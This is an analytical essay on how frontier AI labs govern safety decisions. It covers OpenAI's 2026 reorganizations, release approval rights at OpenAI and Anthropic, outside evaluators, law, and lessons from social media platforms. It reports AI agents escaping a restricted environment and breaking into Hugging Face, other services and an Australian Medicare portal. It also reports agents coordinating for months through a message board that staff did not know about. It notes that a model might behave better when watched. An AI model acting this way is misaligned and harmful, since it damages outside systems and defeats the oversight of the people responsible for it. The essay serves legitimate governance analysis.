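The 2026 reorganizations coincided with the most serious safety failures OpenAI has disclosed. In July, models being tested used a previously unknown flaw to escape a restricted environment. Fortune (2026) reported that they crossed OpenAI's corporate network to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

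The causes of the attack lie mostly in the period before the merger of safety and research, although the merger happened the same month as the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had been working together for months before the attack and leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. For most of that time, Heidecke still ran Safety Systems and Preparedness had its own head.

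The escape isn't strong evidence against the older structure either. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called closely watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". Whoever decided which workloads to watch made a serious mistake, but OpenAI has not said whether that person worked in safety, security or research. A different reporting line would have helped only if it had brought the decision to someone more careful.

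Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The breach happened before the merger, but the government was still unaware of it weeks after the merger.

Outsiders could use that delay to help judge whether bad news gets passed on in the new structure, but they would need to know when OpenAI's staff discovered the breach, whom they told and who decided when to contact Canberra. If staff found it only in September, the problem was detection, as with the message board. If they found it in June, managers under both structures may have held the news back.

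### The August slowdown

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned training runs were still on hold. It had also rated Astra, then an unreleased model, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, which committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI said Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

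The slowdown is the best evidence in favor of the new structure. Weeks after safety had merged with research, the company gave up training time while preparing for a stock market listing. Critics had feared it would no longer do this. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, presented the decision to reporters, so a research executive can evidently defend a delay in public.

But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so Jain or Glaese may have pressed for it or merely carried it out. Even before the reorganization, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level. Fortune (2026) reported on July 25 that experts suspected the models behind the Hugging Face attack had already reached that level. Under heavy pressure from Congress and the press, executives might have paused under any reporting structure.

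If those experts were right, the pause also came late. The models that attacked Hugging Face would already have met the threshold under the older structure, and OpenAI would have missed this or failed to act. Nobody outside the company has the test results needed to settle the question.

The Next Web noted that OpenAI showed restraint in August, after the team most associated with such restraint had gone in July, but accepted that this order doesn't prove a connection. The order is also consistent with the same specialists running the same tests before and after the change and only sending their results to a different person.

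### What happened in the autumn

By early October, OpenAI had cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). It had also warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents.

A second decision to stop makes it less likely that the August decision was a one-off response to bad publicity. It doesn't show that the merger gave safety staff more influence, because the models had also become more dangerous, which would have given even executives with little interest in safety more reason to stop them.

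The safety leader in that headline, David Robinson, had led the writing of the reports for 12 launches. He resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He said the company's reliance on releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted labs to have overlapping safeguards like those at nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI said it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

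Robinson blamed the culture and did not think new rules alone would fix it. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, through nearly every change in the table, and the problem he described was not specific to any one of them. If he is right, the reorganizations may have changed less than either side claims.

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, reportedly for mishandling sensitive information. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied being the source of a leak to the press and said they had acted within the norms of the time. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

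The researchers wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. They have an obvious interest in that interpretation, and a company must be able to protect confidential information. But such fear would weaken any reporting structure, because Jain can pass on only the warnings that staff are willing to give.

### Evidence from the new alert rules

OpenAI's new procedures could eventually provide the kind of figures missing so far. Automated monitors must now alert safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation. OpenAI could publish the number of alerts, how many led to a pause and how often the teams missed the deadline.

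Those numbers would have the same weakness as a platform's response times. Measurement would start only when a monitor detects something, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated for months before anyone noticed. OpenAI would also need to test its monitors by planting examples of bad behavior and reporting how many were detected.

The monitoring may be the best argument for integration. OpenAI says the new controls will add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training. That figure isn't directly comparable with the fifth of all its computing power that OpenAI once promised Superalignment. Executives could withhold computing power from Superalignment without slowing down any product. If OpenAI does build monitoring into each training run, however, a manager who wants to reduce the monitoring will have to change the run, and the safety staff working on that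 run should be able to see the change.

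## Who can stop a model release at frontier labs

OpenAI's staff can pause a training run when a monitor raises an alarm, but under the company's rules they can only advise against releasing a finished model. At Anthropic, a designated officer and the chief executive must both approve the decision to release a model. The boards of both companies have some power to step in, though no lab's board is publicly known to have stopped a release that its executives wanted.

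Labs describe these decision rights in their safety frameworks, the published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or a halt.

### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws, but described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The older framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat.

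Suppose a new model might help a novice make a known biological weapon, which would put it at the High level. The decision would go through these steps:

1. Staff under the head of safety, Saachi Jain, test the model and report the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the evidence shows a High capability or whether it needs deeper tests.
3. Staff write a second report on how someone could use the model to cause harm, which safeguards would prevent it and how much risk would remain.
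4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group's influence ends at the fourth step. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and chair for one-year terms and decide whether to reappoint them. They can also make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". That rule makes some sense, since a committee that could block a decision by failing to meet might also delay an urgent safety fix. But the rule lets a chief executive who expects unwelcome advice release a model without waiting for it.

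Outsiders can't easily tell who gives the advice. The framework doesn't name the group's members, as Obsolete noted when the framework was published. A spokesperson said at the time that the chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was responsible for "all of the evaluation calls" about necessary safeguards. Agarwal has since left. OpenAI also hasn't said who decided on the August 2026 slowdown, according to The Next Web, so it is unclear whether Sam Altman still makes such decisions or has designated someone else.

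A right to advise has little effect if executives don't want the advice. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings may have been unrelated to a release or to the advisory group, but they apparently reached people with the authority to act, so a shorter reporting line would not have helped.

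### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's board committee gained a much stronger right in October 2025, when the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, allowed the change on several conditions.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was to belong to the OpenAI Foundation and have the power to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but not sit on the board. When the company's directors deal with safety, they must consider the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. Sam Altman, an original member of the committee,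 had left it by September 2024.

On paper, the committee has the clearest power to stop a release at any frontier lab, but it has to learn of a problem in time to use that power. The Preparedness Framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, but does not require a release to wait for its review. If Kolter learned of a serious objection the day after a launch, the committee could have the model withdrawn, but some users might already have what they wanted from it. A fixed waiting period between the advisory group's recommendation and the launch would make the committee's power more useful and delay the launch by only a few days.

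### Two approvals at Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic's (2026) list of versions still showed it as current in early December.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to maintain safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. It now treats many of the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them alone. It argues that if a careful lab pauses while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace. That is a fair description of the problem, but the new policy leaves more to judgment, so it matters more who makes those judgments.

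Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the criticism, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they share the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission.

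Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than anyone on OpenAI's advisory group, because the job includes approving relevant development and release decisions. The officer also interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy and monitors whether the work under it has enough resources. But Anthropic has no published procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and the policy doesn't protect the officer from dismissal, whereas EU law gives a platform's head of compliance some protection. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took the job. Someone with those other roles will understand the test results and be hard to ignore, but will also have a stake in the research.

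Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. When the improvement is smaller, the board and the Trust may not see a full report until well after the launch.

### When a lab argues that others are just as dangerous

The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report in one situation, when a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision. Anthropic would be making this argument if it concluded that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but wanted to proceed because rivals' models would pose much the same risk anyway. The chief executive and the officer can't approve the report alone in this situation, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also singles out as a special case.

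Requiring more approvals here makes sense because a company can use this argument to justify almost anything its competitors are doing. The weakness is that Anthropic's management writes the report, so it makes the first judgment about whether the argument plays a "major role". Executives who preferred not to ask the Trust could describe the risk as low in absolute terms. But at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and any of them can report a suspected breach.

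OpenAI handles the same argument by setting conditions. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI admits the change publicly, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's leaders decide whether these conditions hold, and nobody outside management has to agree beforehand. Outsiders can check the conditions more easily than they can find out what Anthropic's board was thinking, but Anthropic's trustees can refuse for reasons that nobody anticipated.

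The companies also differ in who can change the rules. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes and leadership decides, as it does with releases. This matters in practice because Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Revisions can also strengthen oversight. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, the April revision let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

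| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Specialists under the head of safety | Internal subject experts |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group (members not named in the framework) | The experts who draft the Risk Report |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person (not disclosed who decided in August 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule | The board, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role. The policy describes no other veto |
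| Who hears about it | The committee. Employees can ask for a summary | Board, Trust and staff. The public gets a redacted report |
| Who can change the rules | Leadership | Board, after consulting the Trust |

Anthropic's directors have some power even in ordinary cases, since a company's board can normally overrule or replace its chief executive regardless of its safety policy. The Trust's main power is also indirect. Anthropic designed it to elect a growing share of the directors, and eventually a majority. This power is poorly suited to stopping a launch planned for the following week, because replacing directors is slow.

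Management made the most recent decision to stop a release. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI's executives also announced the company's August slowdown themselves. These decisions show that chief executives and their colleagues will sometimes stop, at least when models have become visibly dangerous, but not what would happen if a safety officer or a board committee wanted to stop and the chief executive did not.

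Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI described their decision-makers less precisely in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind required an "appropriate" corporate governance body to accept the safety case for any model that reached a critical capability level before its general release. Meta left the choice between approval, more testing and more safeguards to an unnamed leadership team. Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so directors would find it hard to overrule him on a release. xAI planned to appoint an owner for each major risk, such as cyberattacks, which makes it clear whom to blame but doesn't necessarily give that person the power to delay a release.

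### The three lines model

Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, which auditors call the three lines model. The first line is the people who create a risk and have to manage it, such as the researchers training a model at an AI lab. The second line advises and monitors the first. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board, so that executives can't easily suppress its findings.

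Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied the model to labs in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) and argued for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and a developer may be unable to prevent harm once a model is released. Boards therefore need to know whether the company's precautions work, but most of what they hear comes from the executives responsible for them. Internal auditors could find precautions that are written down but not followed, give directors a more accurate picture, and take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett doesn't think this would be enough to make labs safe, but regards it as an obvious first step that other industries took long ago.

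An auditor wouldn't need to know more about models than the researchers do. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an auditor could have asked who decided which of OpenAI's workloads to monitor closely, what nobody was monitoring, and whether the board knew. These are ordinary audit questions, and somebody would have had to answer them, though that might not have prevented the attack.

Internal auditors can confirm that staff followed a procedure without noticing that the procedure is useless, and their clean report may then reassure directors who ought to be worried. Labs also change their methods so quickly that an annual audit plan could be out of date within months. The evidence from other industries is thinner than the popularity of the three lines model suggests. For example, the studies of banks in the financial crisis looked at chief risk officers, who belong to the second line, so they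 don't show whether internal audit helped.

OpenAI's arrangement doesn't fit the three lines model well. Research is the first line and safety the second, yet both have reported to Mia Glaese since July 2026. The Preparedness Framework also doesn't describe an internal audit function, which would be the third line. Anthropic comes closer to having one, because it promises regular internal reviews and commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its policy. But the outside check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report on time without having to assess whether they should have approved it.

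On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord that resembles the three lines model. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone has fixed the problems found
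- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which hears from all of the above

If the companies do this, Schuett will have got most of what he asked for. The main uncertainty is whether the internal team will be independent. It is supposed to send its reports to the board committee, but it could also work for the executive whose controls it checks. The accord is also voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu reports that Amodei described it as only "a start".

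### Outside evaluators with inside access

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic doesn't want the evaluators to own shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consultancy Accenture.

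Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's power, since bank examiners work for a regulator that can order changes. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them, but METR has no say in whether Anthropic releases a model.

METR's first results under this kind of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5 and examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one.

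METR could still give its view of the overall risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts, who might interpret it differently, can't examine it. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement because METR doesn't profit from a release, but the public still can't check the evidence itself.

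The second publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contains a disagreement. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to stay on good terms with its host would probably have left out the point about the threshold.

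The review came out 16 weeks after the date it covered. METR may have raised the point privately much sooner, but the public could not have used it to object to anything Anthropic did that summer. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, outside reviewers also comment publicly after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. The reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at the report.

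Full outside review is also compulsory only when the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need and the models are "highly capable". Models meet this standard if they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judges whether its own models qualify. METR's doubts about the early warning threshold concern the same kind of judgment, so the Trust has good reason to use its power to request a review earlier.

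OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works on an agreed part of the company's safety practices. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay can do more damage than a redaction, because even an unredacted report comes too late to affect the launch decision if the assessor has to wait until after the launch to publish it.

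Having several assessors may protect OpenAI from one organization's blind spots, but each may find its own part of the work satisfactory while nobody examines how the parts fit together. METR is now inside both companies, so it could notice when one is doing something the other has shown to be dangerous, and could say so if its confidentiality agreements allow it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most specific about who should do what inside a lab. The code helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

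That chapter uses something close to the three lines model. Companies must assign responsibility for owning serious risks, for supporting and monitoring the risk owners, for oversight by a board committee or another independent body, and for checking that the whole system works. The executive who monitors the risk owners must not also be responsible for the core business that creates the risk (the code's examples are research and product development).

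OpenAI's merger of safety with research appears to conflict with that rule because it made Glaese responsible for both. OpenAI could comply without reversing the merger if it has given the code's monitoring role to a different executive. The public would then want to know whether that executive has any control over the testers. A similar problem arises when a chief science officer also approves releases, as Kaplan did at Anthropic.

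California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, doesn't require a lab to give anyone the power to veto a model release. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures it is carried out. It must also explain how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But if a framework gives the chief executive the final decision after hearing advice, the chief executive can release a model against that advice without violating the framework.

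The best-known frameworks also may not be the ones the law enforces. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly for the same purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company may therefore be able to drop some of the promises described above without breaking SB 53, unless it has repeated them in its compliance documents.

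SB 53 does more for people who report problems. A lab may not retaliate against staff who assess or manage critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, if they have reasonable cause. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and pass reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. The ban on retaliation does not cover every employee, so an engineer on a product team who finds a problem might not be protected.

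Under Anthropic's policy, any employee can report a suspected breach, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member receives it. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These rules don't let an employee stop a release, but they give the board a source of information that the chief executive does not control.

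Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two American proposals, neither of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place federal evaluators in AI companies, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI.

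Government evaluators would not depend on a lab continuing to invite them, and a regulator with the power to refuse approval could block a model before launch. Both would also revive Kate Klonick's worry about putting a government agency in charge. That worry seems weaker when the agency is judging whether a model can help build a weapon than when it is deciding whose posts stay up, though an administration could still be slow to approve a company it disliked.

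## Which platform lessons carry over to AI labs

Some people have done safety work at both platforms and AI labs. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led the technical strategy for responsible AI at Facebook before he ran Preparedness, according to his OpenAI speaker biography. Dave Willner helped write Facebook's first content policies and later became OpenAI's head of trust and safety. Their skills evidently transferred, but a lesson about reporting lines carries over only if the condition that made it true at a platform also exists at a lab.

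### Views on the comparison

A former member of Meta's generative AI team writes in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation* that working on AI safety there felt "a bit like speed-running the last fifteen years of content moderation decisions". The author adds that one of moderators' best tools is less effective for AI. Platform staff often caught organized abuse from the speed and pattern of sharing, without looking much at the posts themselves. A chatbot conversation usually has one user and isn't shared, so labs depend more on judging the content, though they can still look for patterns across accounts.

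Willner (2024) explains in *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* that developers steer a model with examples that people or software have sorted into good and bad answers. This sorting is much like a content moderator's job. Errors in the sorting end up in the model. When ChatGPT first launched, it wouldn't give facts about sharks, because OpenAI had taught it that violence was bad. Willner also recalls that 12 Facebook employees who had spent a year classifying child abuse material agreed only about 40% of the time when they worked separately. Experts at a lab will also disagree about whether a test result shows a dangerous capability, and they have far fewer past cases to learn from.

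*What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) draws on experience at TikTok and the French Center for AI Safety. Vykhrest thinks labs can reuse much of what platforms learned, such as building safety in from the start, but notes that platforms amplified what users posted, while frontier AI systems "actively generate, decide and act". In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue that labs and platforms raise different technical questions but the same problem of restraining powerful private companies. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they have some stake in the idea that labs need a similar body.

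Skeptics disagree about what is wrong with comparing AI labs to platforms. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025) objects that lessons from social media are hindsight and don't predict AI's problems. Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that the severe harms people fear from AI are not different in kind from those of the internet and social media. That became harder to believe after AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* raises a more awkward difference. In mature fields of risk assessment, the system under assessment can't subvert the test. An AI model might do so by behaving better when it is being watched, which a hateful post can't do.

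ITIF's objection is stronger against predictions of particular harms than against claims about managers, because a manager who has promised a launch has a reason to play down any warning. But hindsight has also shaped which platform cases are known. Whistleblowers and investigators documented failures, and people rarely leak memos about reporting lines that worked.

### Warnings and the right to decide

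At Facebook and Twitter, managers softened or blocked warnings on the way up. They could do this because the evidence was inside the company and they were also responsible for growth, public relations or political risk. Both are also true at AI labs. Outsiders could at least count hateful tweets, but they can't test a model that a lab hasn't given them access to.

Lawyers can also control information. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, alleges that the company assigned legal partners to researchers in sensitive areas and could "prevent, manipulate, or erase" research that reflected badly on it. An AI lab could do the same with test results.

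According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that carrying out a safety promise involves many detailed choices about "what information is shared with whom, at what time". She had earlier said that Sam Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Directors of AI labs therefore need to hear from safety staff as well as from the chief executive, just as platform directors do. Hearing from safety staff won't help if a model has fooled them, since they can pass on only what they know.

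Safety staff at both platforms could recommend a measure, but executives could refuse it. Executives had a reason to refuse when the measure would slow down something they wanted, and they didn't need approval from anyone outside the company. Labs share these conditions, and launch deadlines add to the pressure. Toner gave the example of a board set up to coordinate safety between OpenAI and Microsoft. In the board's early days, Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. She also mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched a day before a Google event that might have upstaged it. People inside OpenAI later raised concerns that the company had been unable to fully keep its safety commitments.

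The Indian launch suggests that a safety team's right of approval needs a technical lock to enforce it. If engineers can deploy a model without the safety team's key, they can skip the approval by mistake or because they are in a hurry.

The lesson about political exposure only partly carries over. Katie Harbath, who ran Facebook's election policy, was "the face of the people who told us 'no,'" a former integrity worker says in Fox Business' *Facebook's former elections boss now questions social media's impact on politics*. Policy staff had reason to refuse because enforcement decisions often had partisan winners and losers. The same is true of the answers a lab's chatbot gives about elections or abortion, and *Position*, a 2025 paper on social media and AI regulation, notes that AI companies have faced similar allegations of political bias. It is mostly not true of tests of whether a model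 can help make a weapon.

Lobbyists may still want to influence tests for dangerous capabilities, because a published finding that a model is dangerous could lead to stricter laws. Labs should therefore keep lobbyists away from decisions about both dangerous capabilities and how models answer political questions, but the evidence from Facebook directly supports doing so only for political questions.

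### Money and jobs

Platforms tended to underfund safety because its cost was in the budget and its benefits were hard to see, and Superalignment's shortage of computing power suggests labs do the same. David Evan Harris, who worked on Facebook's civic integrity and responsible AI teams, told the same Senate hearing how competition can determine what companies spend on safety. He described a story he had heard at some of the biggest technology companies, in which regulators are a bear chasing the companies. The bear eats the slowest, so each company only needs a safety program slightly better than the worst one.

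Labs have two reasons to spend more on safety than platforms did. First, Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from Social Media’s Tribulations* points out that US law generally shields platforms from liability for what users post but probably doesn't shield AI companies from liability for what their models produce. Second, a bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems will want to know whether the agent obeys instructions. But few customers would notice if a lab skipped half its tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. The platform lesson is therefore more relevant to Preparedness than to the staff who make products reliable.

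At Google, incentives pushed developers to launch products quickly. Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues partly got around this problem by introducing model cards, which describe a model's intended use and how well it works for different groups of people. Because a model card was something staff could launch, the company would reward them for careful evaluation. The Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023) similarly advises trust and safety teams to talk about their benefits, since talking only about harm reinforces the idea that they are a cost center. Neither approach does much to help a team that advises holding off on launches.

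A safety leader's pay is a poor measure of the team's resources. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was offering its next head of preparedness $550,000 a year plus equity. The salary and equity might attract a strong candidate, but they don't guarantee the team any computing power, and the equity gives the head a personal reason to dislike delays.

The pursuit of revenue can also lead a company to weaken its promises gradually. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), Zoë Hitzig, who had helped guide safety policies at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 after the company introduced ads in ChatGPT, though she didn't object to ads in themselves. In an essay reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, she recalled that Facebook once promised users a vote on policy changes and later abandoned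 that promise. She expected OpenAI to follow its advertising principles at first but worried that it wouldn't later. Safety frameworks carry the same risk because the company that wrote one can usually change it.

The last control is the power to remove people. At platforms, executives could change a team's advice by replacing its head, and this was easier when nobody could overrule the founder or owner. Labs differ a good deal in whether anyone can overrule the person in charge. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, so the lesson applies there almost unchanged. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but he was back within days, which suggests that a formal power to remove a chief executive may be weaker than it appears.

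At Anthropic, directors appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust now hold a majority on the board. But Yoshino and Lemos point out that the trustees serve one-year terms, that their governing agreement isn't public, and that shareholders keep some power to override them. Yoshino and Lemos want members of oversight bodies to have fixed, staggered terms and to be removable only for cause. A lab could give its head of safety the same protection, which would probably matter more than moving the job to another department.

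### Fewer decisions, and harder to undo

Platforms make millions of small decisions and can reverse most of them. Twitter, for example, could restore a wrongly removed tweet the next day. A lab can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't take back what users have already learned, and once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. Just Security argues that as long as users can make unlawful images with the chatbot Grok, moderators will only be chasing new versions of the same harm.

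If postponing a release for a week costs a lab $50 million and removes a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage, the delay prevents $100 million of expected damage, twice what it costs. But the lab pays for the delay, while most of the damage would fall on other people. An executive who counts only the lab's own losses could therefore refuse a worthwhile delay.

Labs also make many small decisions that are more like a platform's, such as which agents to monitor and which passwords to give them. LawAI (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute among the organizations that disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks that summer. These organizations have different reporting lines, and one is part of a government, so a poor reporting line is unlikely to be the main cause. The failures also happened without anyone approving a release, so a veto over releases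 would not have prevented them.

Lab safety staff also need access to model training. A moderator can act on a post after someone else has written it, but a model's behavior comes largely from how developers trained it. Forum AI argues that training deserves "the lion's share" of safety investment, because a filter on the finished model should only have to catch rare failures. Safety staff working on training need computing power, training data and researchers who will explain their choices. They are more likely to get these inside the research organization than under the general counsel.

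The need for access is a good reason to put the people who build safeguards under research, but a weaker reason to put the people who evaluate those safeguards there. Evaluators also need access, for instance to check whether training has taught a model to hide bad behavior, but a lab could guarantee it in writing and have them report to someone else. The drawback is that researchers may be less open with them, as product teams sometimes are with a central safety team.

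### Why outcomes would take decades to measure

The small number of releases makes it nearly impossible to measure how a reorganization affects them. Suppose that before a reorganization a lab makes a bad decision in 10% of its releases, and afterwards in 20%. Researchers usually want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The standard formula gives the number of releases they need on each side:

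(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two chances, the middle bracket measures random variation, and the last term is the change to detect. Detecting that change takes about 200 releases before the reorganization and 200 after, or 20 years on each side at ten releases a year. By comparison, Twitter received about 200 hate reports every hour and a half before its takeover.

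Even if a change raised the share of bad decisions from 10% to 50%, researchers would need roughly 20 releases on each side of it to detect the increase. At ten releases a year, that means two years of releases before the change and two years after. OpenAI changed its safety teams or their leaders about once every three and a half months between July 2023 and August 2026, which leaves about three releases between changes.

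Combining data from five labs would cut the 20 years to four, but only if they all made a similar change and then kept it in place. Someone would also have to decide which releases were bad, and harm would be an unreliable guide because a lab can be reckless without causing any, or cause harm that nobody could have foreseen despite taking care.

### What a lab could publish instead

Labs could publish figures about how they make decisions, without waiting for disasters. Each figure can mislead, so the table includes the most obvious way it could.

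| Measure | What the lab would count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finding to decision | Days from recording a serious test result to a named person's decision | Staff may put off recording the result |
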